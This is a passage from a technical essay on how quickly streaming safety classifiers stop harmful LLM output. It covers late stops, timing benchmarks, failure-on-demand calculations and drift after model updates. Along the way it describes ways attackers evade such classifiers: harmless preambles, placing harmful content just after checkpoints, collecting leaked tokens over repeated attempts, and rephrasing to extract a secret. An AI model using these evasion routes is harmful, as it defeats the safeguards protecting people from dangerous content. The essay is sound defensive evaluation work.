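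The 1.17% is a share of all attempts, including those that the input classifier blocked before the model wrote anything, which could not have led to a late stop. The appendix describing the test does not say how many attempts were blocked this way. The output classifier was too late on about 1.5% of the answers it stopped if it stopped 8,000, and on almost 6% if it stopped only 2,000. This higher rate, measured among stopped answers, applies to an attacker who has found a way past the input classifier.

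Cutting each answer at the alarm also assumes that the stream stops instantly. In the earlier time budget, the stream released about 22 tokens between a high score and its end, and the fault in the bug bounty released up to 128. With that much extra text, some of the shortened answers that passed would probably have failed. Grading the same answers again with 20, 50 and 128 tokens added back would test this with little extra work.

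Sharma and colleagues do not report any human check of the grades in this test. If the grader wrongly passed 1% of 9,000 shortened answers, it missed 90 late stops in addition to the 117 it found. People can also disagree about what is harmful, even when they see the whole answer. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), two people labelled the same 1,050 answers. One marked 161 as harmful and the other marked 103. Fragments are probably harder to judge, because the reader also has to decide whether the missing part matters.

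The attackers in this test could not adapt to having answers cut off, for example by asking for the most dangerous step first. The test also graded each shortened answer separately, so it could not detect harm that built up over several attempts. Sharma and colleagues also suspect that some jailbreaks in one of their test sets made the model's answers worse, which made the classifier more likely to flag them. The classifier might flag answers later if a jailbreak did not reduce their quality.

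The tests of the 2026 system on recorded attacks were more lenient, because Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped wherever in the answer the alarm came. They acknowledge in a footnote that this may understate how often attacks succeed. If late stops were as common as in the 2025 test, they would add 1.17 percentage points to the best probe's 1.4% failure rate, nearly doubling it.

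Trials with live attackers avoid this problem, because attackers can submit only the text that reached them. People made about 198,000 attempts against the final 2026 system, over an estimated 1,736 hours, and found one serious jailbreak. These attempts tested the classifiers together with the software that stops the stream, against people who could adapt, so the result is stronger evidence than any test on saved answers. But it doesn't show how much harmful text got out, because an answer with just under half the detail of an unrestricted one counted as a failed attempt.

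### How far into the answer the alarm comes

Studies of other classifiers replay complete answers and record the position of the first alarm:

| Classifier | Position of the first alarm | Harmless answers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | About 50% of harmful answers within the first 10% of the text, over 80% within the first 30% | 2.3% (largest version) |
| PGuard | 86.3% of the harmful answers it caught within the first 10% of the text, 92.3% within the first 20% | 2.3% to 2.8% |
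| SentGuard | 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences | 7.41% |

Li and colleagues say their Streaming Content Monitor needs only the first 18% of an answer on average. The figures for PGuard and SentGuard look even better.

The false-alarm rates in the last column matter because a classifier allowed more false alarms can act on weaker evidence. The three rates come from different collections of harmless answers, so they can't be used to rank the classifiers, but all are far above the 0.05% at which Anthropic's system flagged ordinary traffic. If harmless answers average 160 tokens, as in the speed estimate by Yu and colleagues, stopping 7.41% of them means one false alarm per 2,160 tokens. By Lorden's formula, the minimum delay would be nearly twice as long at the commercial rate of one per 1.2 million tokens. The real difference may be smaller, because harmless answers in safety tests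 often resemble harmful ones, so SentGuard would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic.

SentGuard's 90.5% is an average over five test sets. SentGuard also splits text at commas, so its "sentences" average about ten tokens, and "within two sentences" means within roughly 20 tokens. Yu and colleagues counted a verdict of "uncertain" as an alarm. An operator who released uncertain text would stop fewer harmless answers but stop some harmful ones later.

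The same study shows how slow other classifiers can be. On WildGuardTest, a public collection of prompts and answers, many of them took much longer than SentGuard:

| Classifier | Caught within two pieces | Caught within six pieces | Average piece at the first alarm | Harmless answers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 88.7% | 94.4% | 2.6 | 4.5% |
| WildGuard-7B | 71.5% | 78.5% | 9.2 | 11.0% |
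| Qwen3Guard-Stream (8B) | 52.8% | 67.3% | 13.2 | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.4% | 72.6% | 8.2 | 16.3% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 29.4% | 47.8% | 18.2 | 6.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash are general language models that the researchers asked for a verdict. Qwen3Guard-Stream, however, is built for streaming, and it stopped about as many harmless answers as SentGuard did. If the pieces in this collection are also about ten tokens long, Qwen3Guard-Stream raised its first alarm after about 130 tokens on average, compared with 26 for SentGuard.

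Much of SentGuard's advantage came from training on unfinished answers. A version trained only on complete answers caught 61.3% of the harmful answers in WildGuardTest within two pieces, and first raised an alarm at piece 8.9 on average.

Percentages of an answer are a poor way to compare alarm times because they depend on how long the answer would have been. Yu and colleagues report the share of each answer that SentGuard needed and the number of tokens that stopping early saved. Together, these give a rough estimate of the alarm's position in tokens:

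| Test set | Share of the answer before the alarm | Tokens saved | Approximate full length | Approximate tokens before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 26.7% | 64 | 87 | 23 |
| Safe-RLHF | 18.7% | 90 | 111 | 21 |
| StreamSafe | 9.0% | 164 | 180 | 16 |
| XSTest | 7.2% | 253 | 273 | 20 |
| WildGuardTest | 4.7% | 451 | 473 | 22 |

Measured in tokens, SentGuard is about equally fast on WildGuardTest and BeaverTails. Measured as a percentage of the answer, it seems almost six times as fast on WildGuardTest, almost entirely because the answers there are longer. A developer could therefore improve the percentage by testing the same classifier on longer answers.

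### What alarm positions leave out

Three hypothetical answers show how a good average position can hide a dangerous result. Each has a stopping delay of 20 tokens and a tolerable exposure of 40 tokens.

| Answer | Full length | Harm begins after token | Alarm at token | Position of the alarm | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 20 | 150 | 15% | 150 tokens |
| B | 550 | 480 | 490 | 89% | 30 tokens |
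| C | 550 | 0 | Never | None | 550 tokens |

Answer A has an early alarm by the usual measure, but the user receives 150 harmful tokens. Answer B has a very late alarm, but it is the only answer that stays within the limit. Answer C has no alarm position, so it may not appear in the average.

Answers A and B differ because position is measured from the start of the answer, while exposure is measured from the onset of the harm. Other figures that Li and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of exposure for the Streaming Content Monitor. Their harmful answers averaged about 550 tokens, so 18% of an answer is about 99 tokens. About 46% of the sentences in these answers were harmful, and harmful words were spread fairly evenly throughout, so about 45 of the 99 tokens would belong to harmful sentences. Even if the stream stopped instantly, that would be more than twice the 20-token limit in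 the earlier poison example.

An average also hides the slowest answers, which are the ones a safety limit has to cover. Suppose the half that the monitor caught within the first 10% of the text had alarms at 5% on average, and the next 30% of answers had alarms at 20%. To reach an overall average of 18%, the remaining fifth must have had alarms at about 47.5%:

0.5 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.2 × 47.5% = 18%

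For an answer of 550 tokens, that is about 260 tokens, or nearly 200 words. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case their monitor flags the answer only at its end.

Leaving missed answers out of the average alarm position can make a classifier look faster when it catches less. Suppose one classifier catches ten of 20 harmful answers in the first sentence and misses the rest. A second catches the same ten in the first sentence and the other ten in the ninth. The first classifier's average alarm position is 1 and the second's is 5, although the second is better. Yu and colleagues' average also excludes missed answers. In their WildGuardTest results, GPT-5.5 has an earlier average alarm than WildGuard-7B, even though WildGuard-7B caught more harmful answers within two pieces and within six. The share caught within a fixed number of pieces is a less misleading measure because missed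 answers lower it.

The figures in *PGuard* also cover only the harmful answers it caught, 86.3% of which it flagged within the first 10% of the text. If it caught 85% of harmful answers (an assumed figure), it flagged about 73% of all harmful answers that early. The timing test scored every token, but the paper's accuracy tests scored only every tenth token, which can delay an alarm by up to nine tokens. That delay matters little in a long answer, but it is about a tenth of the average harmful answer in BeaverTails, which is about 87 tokens long.

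Most test answers turn harmful almost immediately, as Kavumba and colleagues found in their data. The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes the same bias in existing safety datasets and points out that a classifier can do well on them by reacting to the dangerous prompt. An alarm on the first few tokens therefore looks timely whether the classifier detected something harmful in the answer or only reacted to the question. These tests also provide little evidence about answers with a long harmless opening, where Cao and colleagues' video guard reacted late.

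Measuring from the onset would solve some of these problems, but only if the onset labels are accurate. Li and colleagues label every content word in a harmful sentence as harmful. If a long sentence becomes dangerous only at the end, these labels could place the onset 20 tokens too early and make a timely alarm look late. They are therefore too imprecise to test a limit of 20 tokens.

### Tests designed for unfinished answers

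Some newer tests try to reproduce streaming conditions more closely. Li, Wu and colleagues, who developed the Kelp classifier, also built StreamGuardBench, a set of 268,000 prompt-answer pairs. They gave prompts from four safety collections to ten open models and labelled the answers. Each classifier that works from a model's activations is tested on answers generated by that same model. This matters because a model's activations may differ when it processes text that it would not have generated itself.

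The labels in StreamGuardBench apply to whole answers, and its streaming score counts an answer as flagged if any token triggers the alarm. An alarm at token 5 therefore counts the same as one at token 500. This means the score doesn't measure how much harmful content a safeguard prevents when it runs during generation, which Li, Wu and colleagues are right to ask about.

SingStreamBench, the test in the *SingProbe Technical Report*, marks the onset of harm. The Ant Group team started with harmful answers whose labels three language models had unanimously confirmed. They added harmless background information or a disclaimer to the beginning of some. For others, they combined the dangerous question with one to three harmless ones, so that the harmful part came after ordinary answers. A language model then read each answer one sentence at a time until the text so far became harmful, and the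 start of the sentence where it stopped is the onset. The full test has 2,428 samples, and people checked a core set of 210 of them.

Answers with harmless openings revealed a weakness that Li and colleagues' data had not. In the table below, a score of 1 again means perfect separation of harmful from harmless tokens, and 0.5 means no better than chance.

| Classifier | Li and colleagues' data | SingStreamBench, checked set | SingStreamBench, full set |
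|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (8B, strict setting) | 0.955 | 0.868 | 0.845 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ loss, rebuilt by Ant Group | 0.956 | 0.953 | 0.934 |
| SingProbe | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.929 |

The three classifiers perform about equally on the older data, but Qwen3Guard-Stream does much worse on answers with harmless openings. Ant Group built both the test and SingProbe, so a comparison by an independent team would be more convincing. However, the rebuilt Anthropic method did about as well as SingProbe, which suggests that the test doesn't simply favour Ant Group's own design.

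These scores still do not measure delay in tokens. Suppose a harmful passage is 100 tokens long. One classifier scores the first 20 tokens no differently from harmless text, but scores the other 80 higher than any harmless token. Another makes the same error on every fifth token instead of the first 20. Both get a score of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, but the first raises its alarm 20 tokens late, while the second can raise it on the first harmful token. SingStreamBench has the labels needed to calculate the delay, so its users could report it as well.

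The Ant Group team also tested whether a classifier can predict harmful text before the model writes it. They took 500 prompts, each with the harmless opening of an answer, and 350 of these openings came from answers that had later turned harmful. They recorded SingProbe's score at the last token of each opening, had the model continue the opening eight times, and used another classifier to judge the continuations. About 12% of all continuations were harmful, but the share rose from about 2% for openings with the lowest scores to 43% for those with the highest. The model's activations therefore contain some information about harmful text it has not yet written.

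That information would be hard to use for stopping answers. Even in the highest-scoring group, 57% of the continuations were harmless, so most alarms at that point would have been false, and the share of false alarms would be far higher on ordinary traffic. A high score could still be a good reason to hold back more text or start a slower check.

Mishra and colleagues studied how much of an answer a classifier needs to detect harm. They collected 41,944 answers from seven open models, of which 3.66% were harmful. They trained five classifiers only on complete answers, then tested them on the first 10%, 20% and so on of each test answer. Their main measure combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful answers caught, across all possible thresholds. A perfect classifier would score 1, and guessing would score about 0.036.

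Given the first 30% of an answer, the classifiers scored about 85% to 95% as high as they did on complete answers. The best one, based on Meta's Llama Guard 3, scored about 0.05 with the prompt alone, 0.78 with 30% of the answer and 0.885 with all of it. The other four made most of their improvement within the first 10% of the answer.

This early signal may come largely from whether the model refuses. In an example from Mishra and colleagues, someone asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. One model begins with "I can't help with" and another with "Sure! Here is how". A classifier that recognises the second opening can flag the answer before the first instruction appears. However, an attacker can tell the model to start with something else, and Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless preamble could defeat early checks. They also acknowledge that an attacker could delay the harmful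 part until just after a checkpoint. In a 550-token answer checked every 10%, the next check would come 55 tokens later.

A live system also can't schedule a check at 30% of the answer, because it doesn't know how long the answer will be. It would have to check at fixed positions, such as every 50 tokens. Mishra and colleagues did not run such a system end to end, and they state that they did not measure how much harmful text a model would produce before the stop. Their experiment shows that the beginning of an answer is informative, which is useful when choosing a classifier, but it doesn't provide an exposure figure to compare with a limit.

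### What a sufficient test would record

To show that a streaming classifier keeps within its limit, a test has to follow the text all the way to the user. For each harmful answer, it should record the following:

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| The earliest token that a careful reader could call harmful | The delay counts from the onset, wherever in the answer it falls |
| The token at which the alarm came, or that none came | Missed answers stay in the results |
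| The last token that reached the user's device | The measurement includes the stopping delay, any hold-back and software faults |
| A person's judgement of the received text, at least for a sample | Someone checks the automatic grader |
| Everything the same attacker received on the subject | Small leaks can add up |

The main result should be the share of harmful answers whose exposure exceeded the tolerable limit, with every missed answer counted at its full exposure. A graph of all the exposures would let other operators apply their own limits. The average exposure is useful for comparing two versions of a classifier, but operators can't use it to show that either is fast enough.

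Researchers should measure false alarms on ordinary traffic, at the same threshold they use to measure timing. Otherwise, a developer could report the timing of a very sensitive classifier and the false alarms of a less sensitive one. They should also run the test at the model's highest output speed, because that is when the most text gets out during the stopping delay.

Showing that failures are rare requires a large test. If none of n harmful answers exceeds the limit, researchers can be 95% confident that the true share that would exceed it is below about 3/n. Showing that the share is below 1% therefore takes 300 such answers, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000. Even if all 210 checked samples in SingStreamBench were harmful and a classifier stopped every one in time, the true share of late or missed stops could be as high as 1.4%. Sharma and colleagues' collection of 10,000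 answers is large enough to test for a much lower share, but it would need onset labels and a measurement of the text received after the alarm.

This calculation assumes that future attacks resemble those in the test. Attackers will look for the questions and styles of answer that delay the alarm most, so a fixed set of attacks cannot establish the worst case. The test should therefore include live attackers and reward them for the amount of harmful text they extract. A bounty that pays only for nearly complete answers gives them little reason to look for a way to get 100 dangerous tokens out before the classifier stops each answer.

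## Whether a streaming classifier counts as a protection layer

To credit a streaming classifier in a layer of protection analysis, an operator needs a probability of failure on demand (PFD) that accounts for late stops. The operator can either give no credit to a classifier that might act too late or count each late stop as a failure.

### Two ways to treat a late stop

If a classifier must act in time to count as a protection layer, the operator compares the worst-case exposure to harmful text with the tolerable exposure. A classifier that exceeds the limit gets no credit, like a shutdown system that always closes its valves too late. If the classifier stays within the limit, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) depends only on how often it misses harmful text.

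This rule works well for equipment whose speed hardly varies, and it prevents a good average from hiding a design fault. It also allows for attackers, who will look for whatever kind of answer delays the alarm. But no classifier would pass, because some harmful answers never raise an alarm. Even if the rule applied only to answers that do, a single alarm 500 tokens after the onset would disqualify a classifier that stopped 9,999 other answers in time.

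The alternative is to add the late stops to the misses:

PFD = share of harmful answers missed + share stopped too late

Plant engineers can do the same when a layer is too slow for only some accidents. Dearden likewise accounts for random overruns of the time limit in the probability of failure on demand (PFD).

Counting late stops as failures gives a classifier credit for the answers it stops in time. But the resulting PFD is an average over a test set, and the classifier fails much more often against someone who finds the slow cases. The PFD also depends on the tolerable exposure, so an operator could lower it simply by declaring a larger amount of harmful text acceptable.

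The best solution is to use each rule for the part of the delay it suits. The stopping delay comes from software and should have a known maximum, so it can be an entry condition:

longest stopping delay ≤ tolerable exposure + hold-back

A system that fails this test stops the text too late even when the classifier raises the alarm on the first harmful token. The 128-token fault in Anthropic's bug bounty is an example. Detection delay varies from answer to answer, so each late alarm counts as a failure on demand.

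### The PFD from published figures

The test in which Sharma and colleagues cut answers off at the alarm provides the numbers for a calculation. Their system failed to block 3.30% of attempts and blocked another 1.17% too late:

PFD = 0.0330 + 0.0117 = 0.0447

The risk reduction is 1 / 0.0447, or about 22-fold. Ignoring lateness would give 1 / 0.0330, or about 30-fold. Lateness therefore cuts the risk reduction by about a quarter, but both results meet LOPA's tenfold minimum and fall within safety integrity level 1.

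This PFD is for the input and output classifiers combined. The output classifier's own PFD again depends on how many answers it checked. The 330 unblocked answers got past both classifiers, and the 117 late stops were failures of the output classifier alone, so the output classifier failed 447 times.

| Answers the output classifier stopped (assumed) | Answers it judged | PFD | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
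| 8,000 | 8,330 | 0.054 | 19-fold |
| 2,000 | 2,330 | 0.19 | 5-fold |

In the second case, the output classifier would not qualify as a layer of its own. Another result in the same paper suggests this too. On a sample of prompts from the bug bounty, 14% of attacks succeeded against the model with only its refusal training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%, a fourfold drop. The output classifier might achieve a larger reduction on its own, because the attacks that reached it had already got past the input classifier and were probably harder than average. But both classifiers are built from the same language model and the same written rules, so a weakness in one may well appear in the other, and an operator should credit the pair as a single layer.

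The true PFD could also be lower than 0.0447. If half of the 330 unblocked answers were harmless, they would not count as demands, and the PFD would be 282 / 9,835, or about 0.029, which is a 35-fold risk reduction. Lateness would matter more in this case, because ignoring it would raise the figure to 60-fold.

The biggest weakness is the choice of attacks. Sharma and colleagues generated ten thousand attempts by combining jailbreak techniques, but aimed them all at only ten questions about chemical weapons. If the PFD were 0.01 for nine of the questions and 0.36 for the tenth, the average would still be about 0.045. The classifier would then reduce an attacker's chance of getting the tenth answer by less than a factor of three.

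### A slow procedure and a short secret

The same system can deserve different credit for different harms. Suppose it has a stopping delay of 20 tokens and has to protect both a long laboratory procedure and a ten-token password. The tolerable exposure is zero for the password and 120 tokens for the procedure, the latter implied by the stricter of Anthropic's two pass marks.

Suppose also that the classifier flags 92% of answers containing the procedure within 100 tokens of the onset, flags 95% within 150 tokens, and never flags 3%. It recognises 95% of passwords by their last token and misses the rest.

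| Harm | Hold-back | Latest alarm that is still in time | PFD | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | None | 100 tokens after the onset | 0.08 | 12.5-fold |
| Procedure | 50 tokens | 150 tokens after the onset | 0.05 | 20-fold |
| Password | None | 20 tokens before the onset | 1 | None |
| Password | 50 tokens | 30 tokens after the onset | 0.05 | 20-fold |

Without hold-back, the system does not count as protection for the password, because the user receives all ten tokens before the stream stops. A more accurate classifier would not change this. The system can be credited with a 20-fold reduction if it uses hold-back and waits for the classifier's final result before releasing the end of the answer.

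Hold-back matters more for the procedure when a user makes repeated attempts than it seems to in the table, which covers single answers. If a typical alarm comes 30 tokens after the onset, each attempt without hold-back releases 50 tokens, so three attempts could give the user 150 tokens, which exceeds the limit. The 12.5-fold credit therefore lasts for about two attempts per user, unless the operator also limits repeated requests. With a hold-back of 50 tokens, a typical attempt releases nothing.

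Even if the operator held back every answer until it was finished, the 3% that the classifier never flags would limit the risk reduction for the procedure to 33-fold.

### Writing the timing requirement

Plant engineers write down what each safety function must do and how fast, in a document called a safety requirements specification. An operator could write a similar one for a streaming classifier. For the poison example, with a tolerable exposure of 20 tokens, it might look like this:

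| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Event to prevent | A user receives more than 20 tokens of instructions for making the poison, counted over all requests |
| Detection | The alarm comes within 40 tokens of the onset |
| Stop | At most 20 more tokens leave the server after the alarm, which allows 45 milliseconds at 436 tokens a second |
| Hold-back | The server keeps the newest 60 tokens and deletes them after an alarm |
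| Permitted failures | Late and missed alarms together affect less than 5% of harmful answers |
| Test set | 1,000 harmful answers with the earliest defensible onset marked by hand; at most 38 may be late or missed |
| End-to-end test | A harmless marker phrase triggers the alarm in the deployed system, and testers count the tokens that reach a user's device at full speed |
| Classifier failure | No text leaves the server until checking resumes |
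| Retest | After any change to the model, classifier, threshold, serving software or maximum speed |

The hold-back of 60 tokens covers the detection and stopping limits in full. When both limits are met, no harmful text is released, so a user can't accumulate it through repeated requests. The tolerable exposure remains as a reserve. At 80 tokens a second, the hold-back delays the start of an answer by three quarters of a second.

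The limit of 38 failures allows for chance. If the true failure rate were 5%, a test of 1,000 answers would produce 38 or fewer failures less than one time in twenty. A classifier that failed on 45 of the 1,000 might meet the requirement, but the test would not have shown that it does.

The operator should also record how fast the system was when it was new. Dearden calls it "perverse" to judge plant equipment by a slower design figure when it performs faster in good condition. If a classifier's slowest accepted alarms came after 15 tokens at launch and come after 35 a year later, it still meets the 40-token limit, but the operator should find out why it has slowed.

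### Drift after a model update

Classifiers do not collect deposits or wear out as valves do. But when the developer updates the model that writes the answers, this changes the activations that a probe depends on.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a later version without changing the probes or thresholds. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 combinations of update and dataset, and fell by more than half in one.

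False alarms rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when a probe trained on the original version of Mistral 7B was used on the version trained to follow instructions. Users would notice that quickly. An update from one instruction-trained Mistral model to the next produced the opposite failure, which would be easier to overlook. False alarms fell to about a twentieth of their earlier rate, but the share of harmful prompts caught dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%.

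A common measure of accuracy is how reliably harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. It fell by less than 0.01 with each change, too little to reveal either one. If an update lowers every score by the same amount, this measure stays the same, but fewer scores reach the threshold.

Shire and Kim found a better check that needs no new labels. The operator runs a saved set of harmless prompts through the updated model and estimates the false-alarm rate from the average and spread of the new scores. Over 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer, this check caught about 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, while a check based on ranking caught only 2%. Shire and Kim's check also cleared about 90% of the other cases.

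Resetting the threshold with the stored prompts brought false alarms back to within about 2% of their target but did not always restore detection. After the largest shift, the reset probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update. The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. When the researchers inserted ten high-scoring harmful prompts into a set of 1,000, the reset probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

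The study used complete prompts and did not measure detection delay, but lower scores would also slow down a streaming classifier that smooths them. In the earlier example of a running average over 16 tokens with a threshold of 2, the alarm would come later if an update lowered every score:

| Drop in every score | Alarm after the onset |
|---|---|
| None | 12 tokens |
| 1 | 17 tokens |
| 1.5 | 23 tokens |
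| 2 | Never |

This resembles the growth in response time that Dearden allows for, except that it happens all at once. Periodic tests make sense for a valve that slows gradually, but the operator of a classifier should run the timing test before each update goes live.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, says in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that developers generally need to retrain probes for each new model version, which is often quick. Retraining avoids the mismatch that Shire and Kim studied, but a new probe can have a different delay, so the operator still has to measure that delay. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to fix newly found jailbreaks. A developer updating that often would have to automate the timing test.

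### What current guidance asks for

Current guidance on safeguards calls for evidence that they work but includes little about how soon they act. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is sufficient. The institute's summary of these five steps doesn't mention response time. A developer could easily add it to the first step, where the institute gives the example of requiring safeguards to prevent people from using the model for cyberattacks.

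*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the institute's account of its work with Clymer and colleagues, proposes measuring the effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards. This measure captures some of the effect of late stops, because leaked text makes the attacker's work easier, but it does not show whether the classifier missed the harmful answer or stopped it too late.

*Frontier Mitigations* says that a trained classifier can check an answer during generation and allow "immediate intervention", but it does not ask for a measurement of how soon the intervention happens. For testing individual safeguards, it suggests three metrics that do not depend on when the alarm comes: precision (the share of alarms that are correct), recall (the share of harmful cases caught), and the rate at which the safeguard detects jailbreaks.

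The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) likewise says that a probe can block an answer before the model finishes it, and names precision and recall as examples of what to test. It also recommends testing all the safeguards together, because weaknesses can appear even when every component works correctly. The 128-token fault was a weakness of this kind, so a developer who followed the advice might have found it. The Forum's *Publications* page lists 23 issue briefs and technical reports up to July 2026, and none has a title about the speed of safeguards.

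Clymer and colleagues assume that the output classifier "immediately blocks harmful responses". When they discuss response latency, they mean the days or weeks a developer needs to repair a safeguard. Timing evidence could still support their safety case's claim that the deployed safeguards are at least as strong as the evaluated ones. The developer could show that the deployed system stops text at least as early as the tested one, at the highest speed users will encounter.

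Sharma and colleagues asked whether their classifier acts early enough and published the 1.17% figure in an appendix. So developers can produce this kind of evidence, even though the guidance does not call for it.

### Attackers who choose their demands

A more basic objection is that a PFD has no fixed value when someone is trying to defeat the safeguard. An attacker can try many jailbreaks, keep the one that works and use it again, whereas pressure rises in a distillation column are not chosen to defeat its shutdown. Even if every attempt independently had a 4.47% chance of success, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 16 attempts. Once the attacker finds a reliable method, the PFD against that method is close to 1, whatever the average was in the test.

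The objection is correct about the PFD of a single answer, so an operator should not multiply 0.0447 by the number of attacks expected in a year and present the result as the risk. That figure is still useful for comparing two versions of a system on the same attacks, or for showing that a design is too slow even against attackers who do not adapt.

The best reply is to measure the whole attack instead of the single answer, as Clymer and colleagues do when they estimate how much time safeguards add to a project. They base the estimate on hired attackers, who should be more skilled than the people they stand in for, have the same resources or better, and earn large payments for success. A separate test estimates how much time account bans add. The developer then calculates

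risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

where the average covers attackers who give up after different lengths of time.

In the earlier example, safeguards added 40 days to a 20-day project. If everyone who persists long enough succeeds, and 70% of attackers would persist for 20 days but only 10% for 60 days, the safeguards reduce the risk sevenfold. If late stops leak enough text to cut the added time to ten days, and half of the attackers would persist for the resulting 30 days, the reduction is only 1.4-fold. Tests with hired attackers can reveal this difference if the test system stops its answers as late as the real one, because the attackers use whatever text reaches them.

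This estimate also goes out of date. If someone publishes a working jailbreak, everyone else can skip the search, and the added time may quickly fall to almost nothing. The developer therefore has to keep paying people to look for jailbreaks after release and fix what they find before many attackers can use it.

The reply is weakest for a short secret, because one successful answer is enough and the safeguards have no long project to delay. If a model has a password in its instructions, an attacker can keep rephrasing the request until an answer containing the password gets past the safeguards. The operator can prevent this more reliably by keeping the password out of the text the model reads.
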